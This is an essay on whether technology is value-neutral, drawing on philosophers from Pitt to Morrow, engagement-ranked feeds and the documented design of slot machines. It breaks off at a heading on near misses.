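# Is Technology Neutral? Slot Machines, Engagement-Optimised Media and the Values Built into Design

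## The claim that technology is neutral, and what a counterexample must show

In the philosophy of technology, the neutrality thesis is the claim that things people make for a purpose, from knives to computer programs, cannot embody values, and that only their uses are good or bad. Slot machines and social media feeds are hard cases for the thesis because their makers measure how people respond to a design and adjust it to get more of the response they want.

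Tristan Harris, a former product manager at Google, attacked the thesis on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2017. "This thing is a slot machine," he said of the phone. According to the transcript, CBS News' *What is "brain hacking"?* (2017), he meant that checking a phone is like pulling a lever that sometimes brings an exciting reward and sometimes nothing, and that a product that works this way builds a habit. He also described Snapchat's "streaks", which count the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged messages. He said some teenagers give their passwords to as many as five friends before a holiday to keep their streaks going. Of the idea that technology is neutral and that people choose how to use it, he said, "This is just not true." He argued that companies want people to use their products in particular ways and for long periods because that is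 how they make money.

That reason is about companies, so a defender of neutrality can accept all of it and reply that the aim is the firm's and the phone is only the means. Gabe Zichermann, a consultant who had helped dozens of businesses make their products harder to resist, made a similar point in the same broadcast. He said the techniques that create dependent behaviour also get people to exercise with a Fitbit, so they can serve good ends or bad ones. Harris made his own case harder by adding that nobody at the companies need be evil or have bad intentions, since competition for attention is enough. If so, the makers may have had no bad aim to build into the product. In *humane technology on 60 Minutes*, the Center for Humane Technology, which Harris co-founded, still names competition for engagement as the real root of the problem.

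### Knives, hammers and guns

Defenders of neutrality usually argue from simple tools. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, which goes on to reject the view, gives the example of a knife that one person uses to murder and another uses to peel an orange for someone who is starving. Defenders say the knife is a mere instrument, and moral judgement does not apply to it. In St. Cloud State University's *Noam Chomsky on Technology & Learning* (2014), Chomsky calls technology "basically neutral" because a hammer can be used either to build a house or to crush a skull. He makes the same comparison for automation in Literary Hub's *Noam Chomsky and José Mujica on the Double Edged Sword of Automation*. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who says that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Her examples are GPS, which she traces to the launching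 of nuclear missiles and which now helps to deliver pizzas, and pop music, which torturers have played on repeat.

The best-known slogan for the claim that technology is neutral comes from the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby: "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* uses it to illustrate the belief, supposedly held by most people, that technologies merely serve our goals.

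Tim Cook, as Apple's chief executive, was more careful. Two months after Harris's interview, he told MIT graduates that technology can do great things but "doesn't want anything", according to Fox Business' *Apple CEO Tim Cook tells MIT grads*. In a 2022 open letter, printed in MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Says Technology Can Change the World for Better* (2022), he wrote that technology is not inherently good or bad and that its impact depends on the values and intentions "we place at the heart of our innovations", a "we" that includes manufacturers. At a privacy summit in Washington, he likened technology to a mirror of the people who use, build and regulate it. Forrester's *Technology Is Not Neutral* compares this with a law of the historian Melvin Kranzberg, "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral", and observes that Cook stopped short of the last clause.

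The view that technology is not neutral "seems the majority position" among philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, and Heyndels found few explicit defences of neutrality. The clear exception is Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). A majority of specialists is modest evidence here, since someone who thinks that tools raise no moral questions of their own has little reason to take up the subject. The neutrality thesis is more widely accepted outside philosophy. Miller calls it a common platitude among the public and technology developers, and the science writer Ball (2026), in *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, finds it "disturbingly resilient" after decades of research to the contrary.

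### Three claims under one name

People who call technology neutral may mean any of three things, and a good argument against one of them can leave the others standing.

The strong version holds that no artefact can embody a value, whatever its design. An artefact embodies a value if the value belongs to the artefact itself and not only to its maker or user. Pitt writes, in a line that Heyndels quotes, that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values". Heyndels accordingly states the thesis as the claim that, necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values. Most philosophers who argue about the neutrality thesis have this version in mind.

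The strong version of the neutrality claim is that no artefact can embody values, so a single possible artefact that does is enough to refute it. Critics can therefore concede that the hammer, the knife and GPS are neutral, and defenders gain little by listing more neutral tools. Heyndels points out that a counterexample would work even if nobody had ever built it. The critics' case therefore does not depend on the most famous example in the field, a set of low bridges on Long Island, which historians dispute.

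This makes the critic's job easier, since she can use an imaginary case instead of researching a real one. But this perhaps helps less than it seems to, because she still needs an argument that the value is in the object. Suppose a station manager wants to keep wheelchair users off the platform and orders a turnstile too narrow for any wheelchair. Such a turnstile is clearly possible, but it refutes the strong version only if the hostility belongs to the turnstile and not just to the manager. A defender will say it belongs to the manager, and finding a real turnstile with this history would not change the defender's mind.

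A defender who loses that argument could retreat to a version that Heyndels calls weak, on which artefacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. The turnstile does not refute this version, because the defender can say that it also embodies something good, such as order on the platform, in equal measure. The critic now needs an artefact whose values don't balance, which means weighing them against each other. Heyndels doubts that such a "calculus of values" is intelligible, but that doubt seems to be a bigger problem for the defender. Without a common scale, nobody can show that the sleep people lose to a feed outweighs its help in keeping friends in touch, but nobody can show that the two are exactly equal either, and the defender needs them to be equal in every case. Heyndels presents this version as a theoretical option and names no one who holds it. The everyday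 remark that a technology has good and bad sides is a much weaker claim, because it allows one side to greatly outweigh the other.

Another version of the claim, which might be called the blame version, concerns responsibility. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* links it to the view that nobody should halt discovery or invention, since the people who use an artefact should take the blame for what follows. The gun slogan fits here at least as well as under the strong version, because it is about who does the killing. A person can accept either version without the other. Cook denied that technology is good or bad in itself but still gave its makers' values a part in the outcome. Heyndels holds that artefacts can embody values but that responsibility still falls on human beings, including designers who are culpably ignorant of a likely harm.

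So the turnstile is the wrong sort of case to bring against the blame version. A better one is a firm that knowingly sells a ladder with a cracked rung. The firm shares the blame when a customer falls, and we can judge this without deciding whether the ladder embodies carelessness. The blame version matters a good deal to media companies. The Consilience Project's *Technology is Not Values Neutral*, an essay that rejects neutrality outright, sums up Facebook's approach (in the essay's words, not the company's) as the view that the technology connects people and what they do after that is up to them.

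### Changing values and embodying them

Critics of the neutrality claim often argue that technologies change what people care about. The Consilience Project describes technology as both "value-loaded" and "values altering", and its best example, the bathroom scale, supports the second description. Once accurate scales were small enough for a bathroom, almost anyone could measure their weight. Weight became more visible than better guides to health, such as blood pressure and cardiovascular capacity, and people came to prize weight loss well beyond its value as a sign of health. The scale's designers need not have wanted this. The essay also asserts a clear correlation between the availability of scales and cases of anorexia. The example is persuasive without this claim, and a correlation would not show that scales cause the illness, since a fashion for thinness could raise both.

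Few people deny that technology changes values in this way. Chomsky could accept the whole story of the scale and still hold that a hammer is neutral. A long drought also changes what a village values, making people prize thrift with water and disapprove of green lawns, but nobody concludes that the drought embodies thrift. So influencing values is not enough to embody them, and it does not seem necessary either. Opponents of neutrality, as Miller describes them, think that an artefact in its context may embody a value whether or not anyone uses it. If the narrow turnstile can embody hostility, it presumably does so before it has stopped any passengers.

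The Consilience Project offers less support for the claim that technology is "value-loaded". It reasons that people create every technology to pursue some value, such as communication and access to information in the case of smartphones, and concludes that technologies are "embedded with values from the start". A defender of the strong version of the neutrality claim would agree that the designers had values but deny that those values passed into the object. *On Guns and other Devices* leaves a similar gap when it contrasts a society in which guns circulate freely with one that controls them strictly. The two societies surely differ, but the difference is an effect of guns, and the strong version is compatible with guns having effects.

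### Artefacts and their functions

In this debate, an artefact is a thing that people have made to perform a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this definition excludes waste and by-products, because people produce those without a purpose in mind. It includes software, since programmers write it to do a job. "Technology" can also mean a whole system of equipment, organisations and people, and Heyndels thinks the neutrality thesis is much harder to defend in that sense, because the people in the system obviously have values. With a phone app, it is less clear where the object ends and the firm begins, because the firm never stops revising it. Harris remarked that the telephone of the 1970s, by contrast, did not have a thousand engineers on the other side of it, updating it every day to be more persuasive.

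A function is what an artefact, or a part of one, is for. Often the designer's intention determines the function. A light switch, for example, is for turning lights on and off. But philosophers also recognise functions that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen the bonds within a tribe, which may help to explain why the tribe keeps it, even if no member has noticed the effect. Heyndels uses the philosophers' term "aetiological function", or more plainly "selected function", for an effect that explains why a thing exists or persists. Pumping blood is the selected function of the heart. The idea also suits products that firms develop by trial. If a company tests ten versions of a button and keeps the one that brings most people back, then bringing people back is the selected function of that version, regardless of what the staff intended.

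An affordance is an action that an artefact makes possible or more likely for a given user in given circumstances. A feed that scrolls without end affords continued scrolling and has no natural place to stop. Neither this definition nor that of a function mentions values. The philosophical dispute is largely about whether a function or an affordance can bring a value with it.

### Rewards, engagement and ranking

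A variable reward follows an action unpredictably, and only some of the time. For example, one lever might pay out on every tenth pull, while another pays out once in ten pulls on average but may pay twice running and then not at all for thirty. A person can learn when the first lever is due to pay, but any pull of the second might be the one that pays. In the mid-twentieth century the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues found that animals rewarded on the irregular schedule respond fast and steadily, and keep responding long after the rewards stop. Slot machines pay gamblers on this kind of schedule.

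Harris's comparison depends on unpredictable rewards, since a glance at the phone may or may not turn up a new like. Ramsay Brown, co-founder of Dopamine Labs, a start-up that wrote code to time the rewards inside other firms' apps, went further on *60 Minutes*. He said that Instagram holds some likes back and releases them in a burst when an algorithm predicts that this will change the user's behaviour. Brown spoke as an outsider, and none of the biggest technology firms would talk to the programme on the record. His claim is therefore weak evidence about Instagram, though it is better evidence that his own line of business existed and had customers.

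Engagement is measured user activity, such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments and return visits. CBS News reported that most technology companies equate it with improving the user's experience. However, a measure of time spent does not show whether the user enjoyed that time or regrets it. Engagement also brings in money, because the longer people look at a screen, the more advertisements they see and the more data the company collects. By 2017, advertisers' spending on social media had doubled in two years to more than $31 billion.

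A feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app shows to a user. There are usually far more candidates than anyone could look at, so software has to put them in order. A typical system takes each candidate and estimates, from records of what this user and many others did before, how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first. For a feed that counts only likes and comments, the sum is:

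score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

This total is the feed's ranking objective, which the algorithm is designed to increase. Some invented numbers show how much the weights matter. A like always counts as 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts as 1 | Score if a comment counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
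| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| A political quarrel | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The photo ranks first when likes and comments have equal weights, but the quarrel ranks first if someone at the company decides that a comment should count five times as much as a like. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases. The score leaves out whether the user was glad to have read the quarrel, unless the company also predicts that, for instance from surveys, and gives it its own weight.

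## Bridges, guns and dikes: how philosophers argue over values in objects

Philosophers who deny that technology is neutral often cite the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, outside New York. The political theorist Langdon Winner made them famous in his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). As Miller retells the story, the planner Robert Moses deliberately made the bridges too low for buses to pass under. This kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches, while people with cars drove through without noticing the restriction.

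Winner took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. He also quotes another planner, Lee Koppleman, who said Moses "had made sure that buses would never be able to use" his parkways. This supports the claim that Moses wanted buses off his roads for good, but it doesn't mention race. To show a racial motive, one also has to know who rode the buses and why Moses objected to them.

Two replies appeared in the same journal issue in 1999. Bernward Joerges disputed Caro's evidence and pointed out that the rules already kept buses and lorries off parkways. If so, higher bridges would not have let buses through, and Moses had an ordinary reason to build low, since extra clearance would have wasted money on a road for cars. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper cited a timetable as evidence that buses do reach Jones Beach, the best known of the beaches, and in their subtitle they class the story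 among "urban legends".

None of this defeats the case against neutrality, which needs only a possible bridge built low to keep a disfavoured group out. Miller therefore takes no side in the historical dispute and treats Winner's account as true for the sake of argument. But the example was also supposed to show that planners really do this and get away with it, and an invented bridge can't show that. Miller relies on this factual claim when he argues that an open attempt to restrict Black people's access would probably have met opposition, whereas the bridges escaped the usual political checks.

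### Pitt's demand to see the value

Joseph Pitt, whose 2014 paper is the most explicit defence of neutrality, rejects the bridge example on grounds that would stand even if Caro was right about everything. Miller reconstructs his argument in three steps:

1. If artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artefacts, that is, to find them by observation or investigation.
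2. Nobody can identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

To support the second step, Pitt imagines a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses and asks the critic to point to the value. If she points to the arrow that marks the clearance, she has pointed to a distance. The drawing has plenty of other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one of them a human value and the rest engineering. He finds the same problem in the finished bridge, where he sees bricks, stones and pavement and asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

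He adds that people disagree about what an object stands for. The football stadium at Virginia Tech is a sign of prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players, so Pitt asks whose values it would embody. Miller replies that the design limits the possible readings, because nobody would take a dingy set of a dozen bleachers for a sign of prestige. Pitt also observes that objects can fail to serve their makers' purposes. If manufacturers had responded to the low bridges by selling lower buses, Black passengers would have reached the beach. Miller grants this but thinks it shows only that consequences are fallible evidence of what a design embodies.

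Much depends on what a value is. Pitt defines it as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, where the endorsement motivates action. Objects can't endorse anything, so this definition nearly rules out values in objects from the start. Miller objects that it risks begging the question. Heyndels adds that it confuses the act of endorsing with the thing endorsed, since people can endorse fairness, but fairness is not itself an endorsement.

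Pitt does allow that technology carries values, but in a sense he finds trivial, because the result of any human decision carries them too. Suppose an engineer has to choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a much cheaper new one. She has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and no amount of data will settle that unless she also judges how bad a collapse would be compared with the money saved. The ceiling reflects that judgement. Ten years earlier, in *Ethical Colonialism*, Pitt (2004) had argued that any normativity in making and using artefacts lies in people's decisions, and that the emphasis should be on the decision-makers. By "colonialism" he means the attempt to treat everything in the world as an actor with moral value.

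Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that decisions built into materials last unusually long. The New York subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. Its builders could have planned for disabled passengers, but the city would now have to dig up much of the system to accommodate them, and move the water, power and communications lines around it. This is a good reason to care about what goes into a design, although it applies unevenly to software. A company can change the weights in a ranking formula far more easily than a city can move a tunnel. But old code can also be hard to replace. Miller notes that in 2016 computers from the 1970s, using eight-inch floppy disks, still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

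### Where Pitt's argument fails

Miller attacks both of Pitt's premises, and Heyndels, who also rejects neutrality, thinks that he does so for the wrong reasons.

Miller rejects Pitt's premise that embodied values must be identifiable, arguing that whether a value is present doesn't depend on whether anyone can detect it. He imagines a blind woman who loves archery but cannot recognise the excellence that an archer may embody. Heyndels replies that she might recognise it from the way the archer talks or from the steadiness of the draw, which she could feel. In any case, a value need not be identifiable by everyone. A programmer could tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, even if someone who can't program could not. Miller also argues that values in technology are effective because people tend to overlook them, but Pitt's premise allows for values that are easy to miss.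 To refute the premise, Miller would need an example of a value that nobody could ever identify, and he offers none.

Miller disputes the premise that nobody can identify values from artefacts by pointing to cases where the values seem easy to see. One is a computer game that teaches girls to program, whose design documents name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Another is a "danger" sign, which embodies safety partly through its shape and the way it reflects headlights, because it can protect people only if they can read it. Heyndels doubts that these examples would persuade Pitt, who can agree that only certain materials will carry a message and still say that the materials are neutral with respect to it.

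Heyndels thinks the more basic mistake is to treat an artefact as a mere physical object. A physical description can include a hammer's mass and shape, but not whether the hammer is bad or broken, because that depends on what a hammer is for. Functions can still be investigated. Biologists discover what organs do, historians find out what builders intended, and sociologists uncover effects of objects that their users have never noticed. So Pitt's test with the drawing proves too much. Nobody can point to a corkscrew's purpose on a drawing of one, so the test would wrongly imply that corkscrews have no purpose.

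This reply is strong as far as functions go, but Heyndels still needs to connect functions to values, and uses intentions to do so. People can approve or disapprove of an intention, so a historian who finds that a racist aim explains a bridge has identified a moral value, or its opposite, from the bridge. Pitt could object that the historian has found racism in Moses and that the bridge is only evidence of it, much as a poisoned cup is evidence of the poisoner's malice.

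### Sea dikes and designed functions

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes try to close this gap with an artefact whose function is already a value. They first rule out easy cases such as a rare stamp, which is valuable but does not embody that value, because rarity is not one of its physical properties. They argue that an embodied value must be "final", meaning that the artefact is more than a means to something valuable elsewhere, and "extrinsic", meaning that the value depends on human standards and circumstances. Miller illustrates this dependence with a gun floating in outer space, which is neutral because it has no context of use. If aliens found the gun and it could not harm them, it would not embody for them whatever value it embodies for us.

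Van de Poel and Kroes contrast a knife with a sea dike. A knife's function is to cut, which is clearly distinct from the good or bad that results from cutting. A sea dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which can "hardly be distinguished" from safety from flooding, the value for which engineers design it. If a dike has that function, it seems to follow that it embodies that value.

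But a dike's function can be described in more than one way. It also holds back water, and described that way it looks much like the knife, since a landowner could build a dike to push floodwater onto a neighbour's fields. Van de Poel and Kroes can reply that sea dikes are not for that, but this reply relies on what the designers wanted, and Pitt will say that safety was the designers' value all along. The example does at least answer people who think all functions resemble cutting, because it is hard to say what some artefacts are for without mentioning something people care about.

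### Miller's three conditions

Miller offers a principle that relies less on what the designer says. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. An investigator can apply this by asking why a feature is there, as Winner did when he wondered why the overpasses were so low.

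The principle best fits the most terrible example in this literature, the philosopher Eric Katz's comparison of the furnaces in Nazi death camps with ordinary cremation furnaces. The camp furnaces had more chambers, to speed up the burning, and no ornament. They also mixed the ashes of different people, since no grieving family was going to bury them. It is hard to think of a reasonable justification for that combination of features other than disposing of large numbers of murdered people.

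Ordinary cases are less clear. Miller mentions city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. But the bars can also help elderly people stand up, and a council could say that this was their purpose. Moses's bridges are unclear for the same reason. If the law kept buses off the parkways anyway, saving money is a reasonable justification for building the bridges low, and they fail Miller's test even if Moses was as prejudiced as Caro believed. Features of commercial products nearly always have some innocent justification, such as convenience, so few of them will pass the test.

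Miller says in a note that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and two of his examples do not meet them. Early colour film captured light skin well and dark skin badly, and photo laboratories calibrated their colours with a card that showed a white woman. In 2009 two users posted a video of an HP camera that followed a white woman's face as she moved but not a black man's. Miller thinks these products may reveal their makers' tacit judgements about whose needs mattered. Probably nobody designed the camera to ignore black faces, so an account of what is wrong with it has to allow for unintended effects.

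### Functions that nobody intended

Heyndels accounts for such effects by combining two distinctions. The first is between intended and unintended effects. The second is between a selected function and a system function, which is any contribution a thing makes to a larger system, whether or not that contribution explains why the thing is there.

| | Somebody intended it | Nobody intended it |
|---|---|---|
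| **Selected function** | A sea dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens the bonds of a tribe |
| **System function** | A sea dike works with canals and pumping stations to control water | A camera that fails to follow black faces adds to racial inequality |

Heyndels regards intended selected functions as the central cases of embodied value, especially when most people keep using the object as its designer meant. In the case of the camera, Heyndels argues that a product that adds to an unjust inequality goes against fairness even if its makers meant well.

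That second argument may apply to too many objects. Heyndels admits that system functions are extremely inclusive, since a water bottle on a desk contributes to its owner's health, family, sports club and employer, and even to the global economy. Some of those systems will do harm. If any contribution to a harmful system is enough for an artefact to embody something bad, then water bottles embody something bad too, and a defender of neutrality has little reason to worry about a claim that is true even of water bottles. Heyndels could require the contribution to be large or direct, but offers no rule for this.

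Unintended selected functions avoid the difficulty because the effect has to explain why the object is still around. Heyndels's examples are mostly benign, such as totem poles and football shirts, which bind groups together, and Heyndels draws no moral conclusion from them. But a harmful effect could work the same way. Suppose a company keeps a feature because it brings people back to an app, and the feature does this by making them anxious when they are away. The anxiety would be part of the reason the feature survived, even if nobody at the company wanted it and nobody knew about it. The water bottle is different because its place in the global economy does not explain why it is on the desk.

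### Guns and what they make likely

Other critics of neutrality focus less on where an artefact came from than on what happens when someone uses it. Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun does more than serve its holder's will, because it makes the holder a potential gunman and an adversary a potential victim. In a shooting, he attributes agency to the person and gun together, but adds that this does not deny human responsibility.

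Miller tests this against experience. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it was "like becoming a superhero" and that sooner or later he would have pulled the trigger. Miller asks which experience is more valid, and worries that Verbeek's kind of argument persuades only people who have felt what it describes.

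We may not need to choose. What a gun affords depends on the user and the circumstances, and both differ between a soldier behind the lines and a boy on a dangerous street. In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2021), Michael Klenk uses affordances to argue that artefacts embody values through the actions they make more likely, where people have reason to value or deplore those actions. We can therefore find out what values an artefact embodies by studying how people act with it, without knowing what its designer intended.

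Klenk also objects that van de Poel and Kroes tie an artefact's value to its designer and so leave no room for the value to change. If a fortress built for war now holds a children's museum, it is odd to say that it still embodies the values of war when it now affords only museum visits. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, sides with Klenk against the account based on designed properties. Heyndels instead answers the objection by counting later users' purposes as well as the designer's. On most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but killing became one of its functions once that use helped to explain why people kept making it.

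One difficulty with affordances is that the same object can have many good and many bad ones. A kitchen knife, for example, affords both cooking and stabbing. Klenk's definition includes only what an artefact makes likelier, but this raises the question of how much likelier, and compared with what. A defender of neutrality can also say that if the rifle is a broomstick to one person and a source of power to another, the value lies in the pairing of person and thing, not in the thing alone. Klenk can accept most of this, since he thinks that affordances depend partly on facts outside the artefact. He and the defender then disagree about whether a property that a thing has only in relation to people can count as the thing's own. We do call arsenic poisonous, although it is poisonous only to certain creatures at certain doses.

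### Decent people and bad outcomes

David Morrow argues against neutrality without asking whether objects contain values. In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (2013), he takes neutrality to be the claim that an invention can do harm on balance only if the people concerned have "vicious" preferences or act in ignorance. A preference is vicious if we may condemn someone merely for having it, such as a wish to see an ethnic group oppressed. Ordinary impatience and an unwillingness to routinely make large sacrifices for strangers are not vicious.

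Morrow's model comes from microeconomics. An invention reduces the money, time or emotional effort needed to do something, and people tend to do more of it as a result. He imagines Iris, a lover of musicals who lives three hours from New York. Suppose that a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local production is worth 5, and each hour of travel subtracts 1 (the numbers are invented). After the round trip, Broadway is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she sees the local show. A new train then cuts the journey to one hour each way. Broadway is now worth 10 − 2 = 8, so she goes. Her tastes have not changed, and the train has not forced her to do anything.

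The same mechanism can leave everyone worse off. Overfishing a large fishery is difficult with traditional methods and easy with industrial ones. Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground, and new equipment lets each boat take an extra tonne of fish. Each extra tonne sells for $1,000 but reduces future catches by $3,000, and the ten boats share that loss equally. A skipper who takes the extra tonne gains $1,000 and bears $300 of the loss, so she is $700 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten skippers take it, each gains $1,000 and loses $3,000, ending up $2,000 worse off. None of them is wicked, and any one who holds back alone gives up $700. Morrow finds the same pattern in the growth of suburbs, the burning of fossil fuels and the nuclear arms race.

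His other kind of case involves a single person who gives too much weight to the near future. Learning an instrument is often dull or frustrating at first and rewarding years later, while television is entertaining right away. Before television, the alternatives to an evening of practice were less tempting. Now she may give up the instrument to watch television and be worse off in the long run, even though she is no more impatient than before.

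A defender of neutrality might reply that greed and impatience are vices, and without them neither problem would arise. Morrow answers that morality does not require people to constantly sacrifice their own interests, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve nothing, and that impatience is a minor weakness rather than a moral failing. He adds that even if these were vices, nearly everybody has them. Saying that technology would be neutral if people were saints is like blaming a toxic insecticide's harm on the human body's sensitivity to it.

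A stronger objection to Morrow concerns his clause about ignorance. People who watch television every evening may not realise what they will lose by it. If so, the bad result is due to their ignorance by Morrow's own formulation. It is often hard to tell someone who underestimates a future loss from someone who knows about it and doesn't care enough. The fishing case is less open to this objection, because every skipper could understand the whole calculation and still take the extra tonne.

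Morrow accepts that even the Nazi gas chambers might be neutral in his sense, since their effects depended on the vicious preferences of Hitler and his subordinates. For Katz and Miller, the death camps are the plainest refutation of neutrality. These positions are compatible because they target different claims. Katz and Miller use the furnaces to refute the claim that an artefact cannot embody a value, while Morrow uses the fishing boats to refute the claim that harm always comes from users who are bad or ill-informed. Pitt could therefore accept everything Morrow says about fishing and still deny that the nets embody values.

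Robson and Tsou (2023) printed new chapters by Pitt and Morrow one after the other in *Technology Ethics*. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) compare the two in *The Ethics of Technology*. They report that Morrow now uses social media as a case and argues that the design of the platforms fosters echo chambers and addictive use. They say Pitt has kept to his two main points, that values would have to be empirically detectable and that a proper definition of value excludes purely technical attributes. They side with Pitt, partly because Morrow's observations about behaviour do not prove that there are values in the technologies themselves. This objection is correct if the question is whether objects embody values, but it does not affect Morrow's original argument that decent people can do harm because of what a technology makes easy.

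### Who gets excused

Pitt also suspects his opponents of offering an excuse, because if guns have values of their own, a killer can share the guilt with his gun. "Machines don't make you do anything," he writes in a passage that Miller quotes, so a person who chooses to commit an act with a machine "can't blame the machine".

Miller replies that people can also use the neutrality view as an excuse. Weapons companies defend themselves by saying they only supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with the technical side of buildings. In his memoirs, he admitted exploiting "the technician's often blind devotion to his task", which he attributed to the seeming moral neutrality of technology. Since people have misused both views, we can't learn much from the misuse about which is true.

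Miller also disputes Pitt's claim that machines never make people do anything. A wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbours walk round it, and an uncomfortable toilet seat gets employees back to work sooner. These examples count against the claim as Pitt worded it, but they do not quite show that a gun makes someone kill. A wall takes an option away, whereas a gun adds one, and the person who uses a new option has still chosen to. Miller's smartphone example is closer to the disputed cases. Drawing on Taylor Dotson's work, he says that phones lure their owners with an endless stream of information, which relieves boredom without the anxiety of talking to strangers.

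To explain such cases, Morrow suggests that most people have some wish to behave badly and some aversion to doing so, and that they behave well as long as the aversion is stronger. An invention can lead them to behave badly by making the bad act easier. The internet, for example, has made it emotionally easier to say hurtful things to strangers. Morrow models the person's bad preference and the easier opportunity separately, so one can say what each contributed.

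We can blame designers more without blaming users less. If a council removes the speed bumps outside a school and a driver then races past it, we can blame the council for a foolish decision and still blame the driver just as much. Pitt seems to have moved some way towards this view. According to Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi, he now assigns responsibility to the societies and institutions that select, deploy and regulate technologies, as well as to users. They credit him with a more useful ethics than Morrow's, which emphasises designers. Perhaps it is more useful, but that is not evidence about whether objects can embody values.

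Rejecting neutrality also doesn't require holding inventors liable for what people do with their inventions. Morrow rejects it but still thinks that mostly unrestricted research may be the best policy, because the distant effects of an invention are so hard to predict and the threat of punishment would discourage useful work. He is more hopeful about comparing designs. For example, someone choosing between an easy and a hard version of a website about political candidates' records can foresee that well-funded interest groups will consult the hard version but ordinary voters won't, while some voters will consult the easy one.

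### Two questions to ask of a design

Evidence alone will not settle this philosophical disagreement, but the disputes raise two questions that evidence can answer. One, which comes from the work on functions, is whether a feature is there because of the effect in question. An investigator might look at a designer's plans, or at a record of which versions a company tested and which it kept. If it is, the effect is not accidental, and a defender can no longer blame it on misuse.

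The other question, which comes from Klenk's affordances and Morrow's costs, is whether behaviour changes when the design changes but the people stay the same. Answering it requires comparing the same people, or two groups that are alike, under different designs. If they behave differently, the users' characters and wishes cannot be the whole explanation.

An object's effects can differ from what its designers intended. Industrial fishing gear changed how much people fished, but nobody developed it to empty the sea. Moses's bridges may be an example of the opposite, a design meant to have an effect it did not have. If Caro was right about why they were low and Joerges was right that the rules kept buses off the parkways anyway, then the bridges were built low to keep people from the beach, but raising them by a metre would not have let any more buses through.

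## The slot machine: what its design rewards

A slot machine takes a bet, spins a set of reels and pays the player if certain symbols line up. On early mechanical machines, pulling the handle set the reels turning, and a pin dropping into a groove stopped each one. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll (2005) writes in *Digital Gambling* that electrical parts arrived in 1963 and computer chips in the 1980s. The chips let designers control what players see and hear almost independently of what they win.

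Historians still argue about why Moses's bridges were low, but the reasons for the slot machine's design are much better documented, in a patent, manufacturers' design sheets and Schüll's interviews with game developers in Las Vegas.

### From the button to the reels

A modern slot machine contains a random number generator, a program that runs through a series of numbers whether or not anyone is playing. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) puts the series at about 4.3 billion values and the speed at about a thousand a second. When the player presses the button, the machine takes the number the generator has reached and looks up where the reels should stop. The reels then spin only to display that result. On North American machines, earlier results don't affect later ones, so a machine that has paid nothing all evening is no more likely to pay on the next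 spin.

At first, each number stood for one stop on the reel, which limited the size of the jackpot. If three reels each have 22 stops and one jackpot symbol, they can stop in 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 ways, only one of which lines up all three jackpot symbols. At $1 a spin, a $10,000 jackpot would cost the casino an average of about 94 cents per spin, leaving almost nothing for smaller prizes or profit.

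In *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*, the inventor Inge Telnaes (1984) removed this limit by giving the generator more numbers than the reel has stops. Suppose it picks from 64 numbers, or "virtual stops", and only one stands for the jackpot symbol. The other 63 are spread over the remaining 21 physical stops. Three jackpot symbols now line up once in 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 spins, so the casino can offer $100,000 at an average cost of 38 cents per spin. But the player still sees a reel on which the jackpot symbol fills one of 22 stops. Anyone who works out the odds from the visible reels will think the jackpot is about 25 times as likely as it is.

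Casinos installed such machines. For *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, Harrigan and Dixon used freedom of information requests to get the design sheets for four games approved in Ontario, Canada. Two of the games had traditional reels. Double Diamond Deluxe had 72 virtual stops on each reel, which gives 373,248 combinations, and The Phantom of the Opera had 256, which gives nearly 17 million.

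Telnaes developed the invention because large jackpots attract players, one standard set of reels is cheaper to build and service, and the electronics make cheating harder. He also observed that players avoid machines with more reels or stops because they look harder to win on, and that this impression may influence them more than published odds. He concluded that it is important to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has", within the law.

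### Near misses

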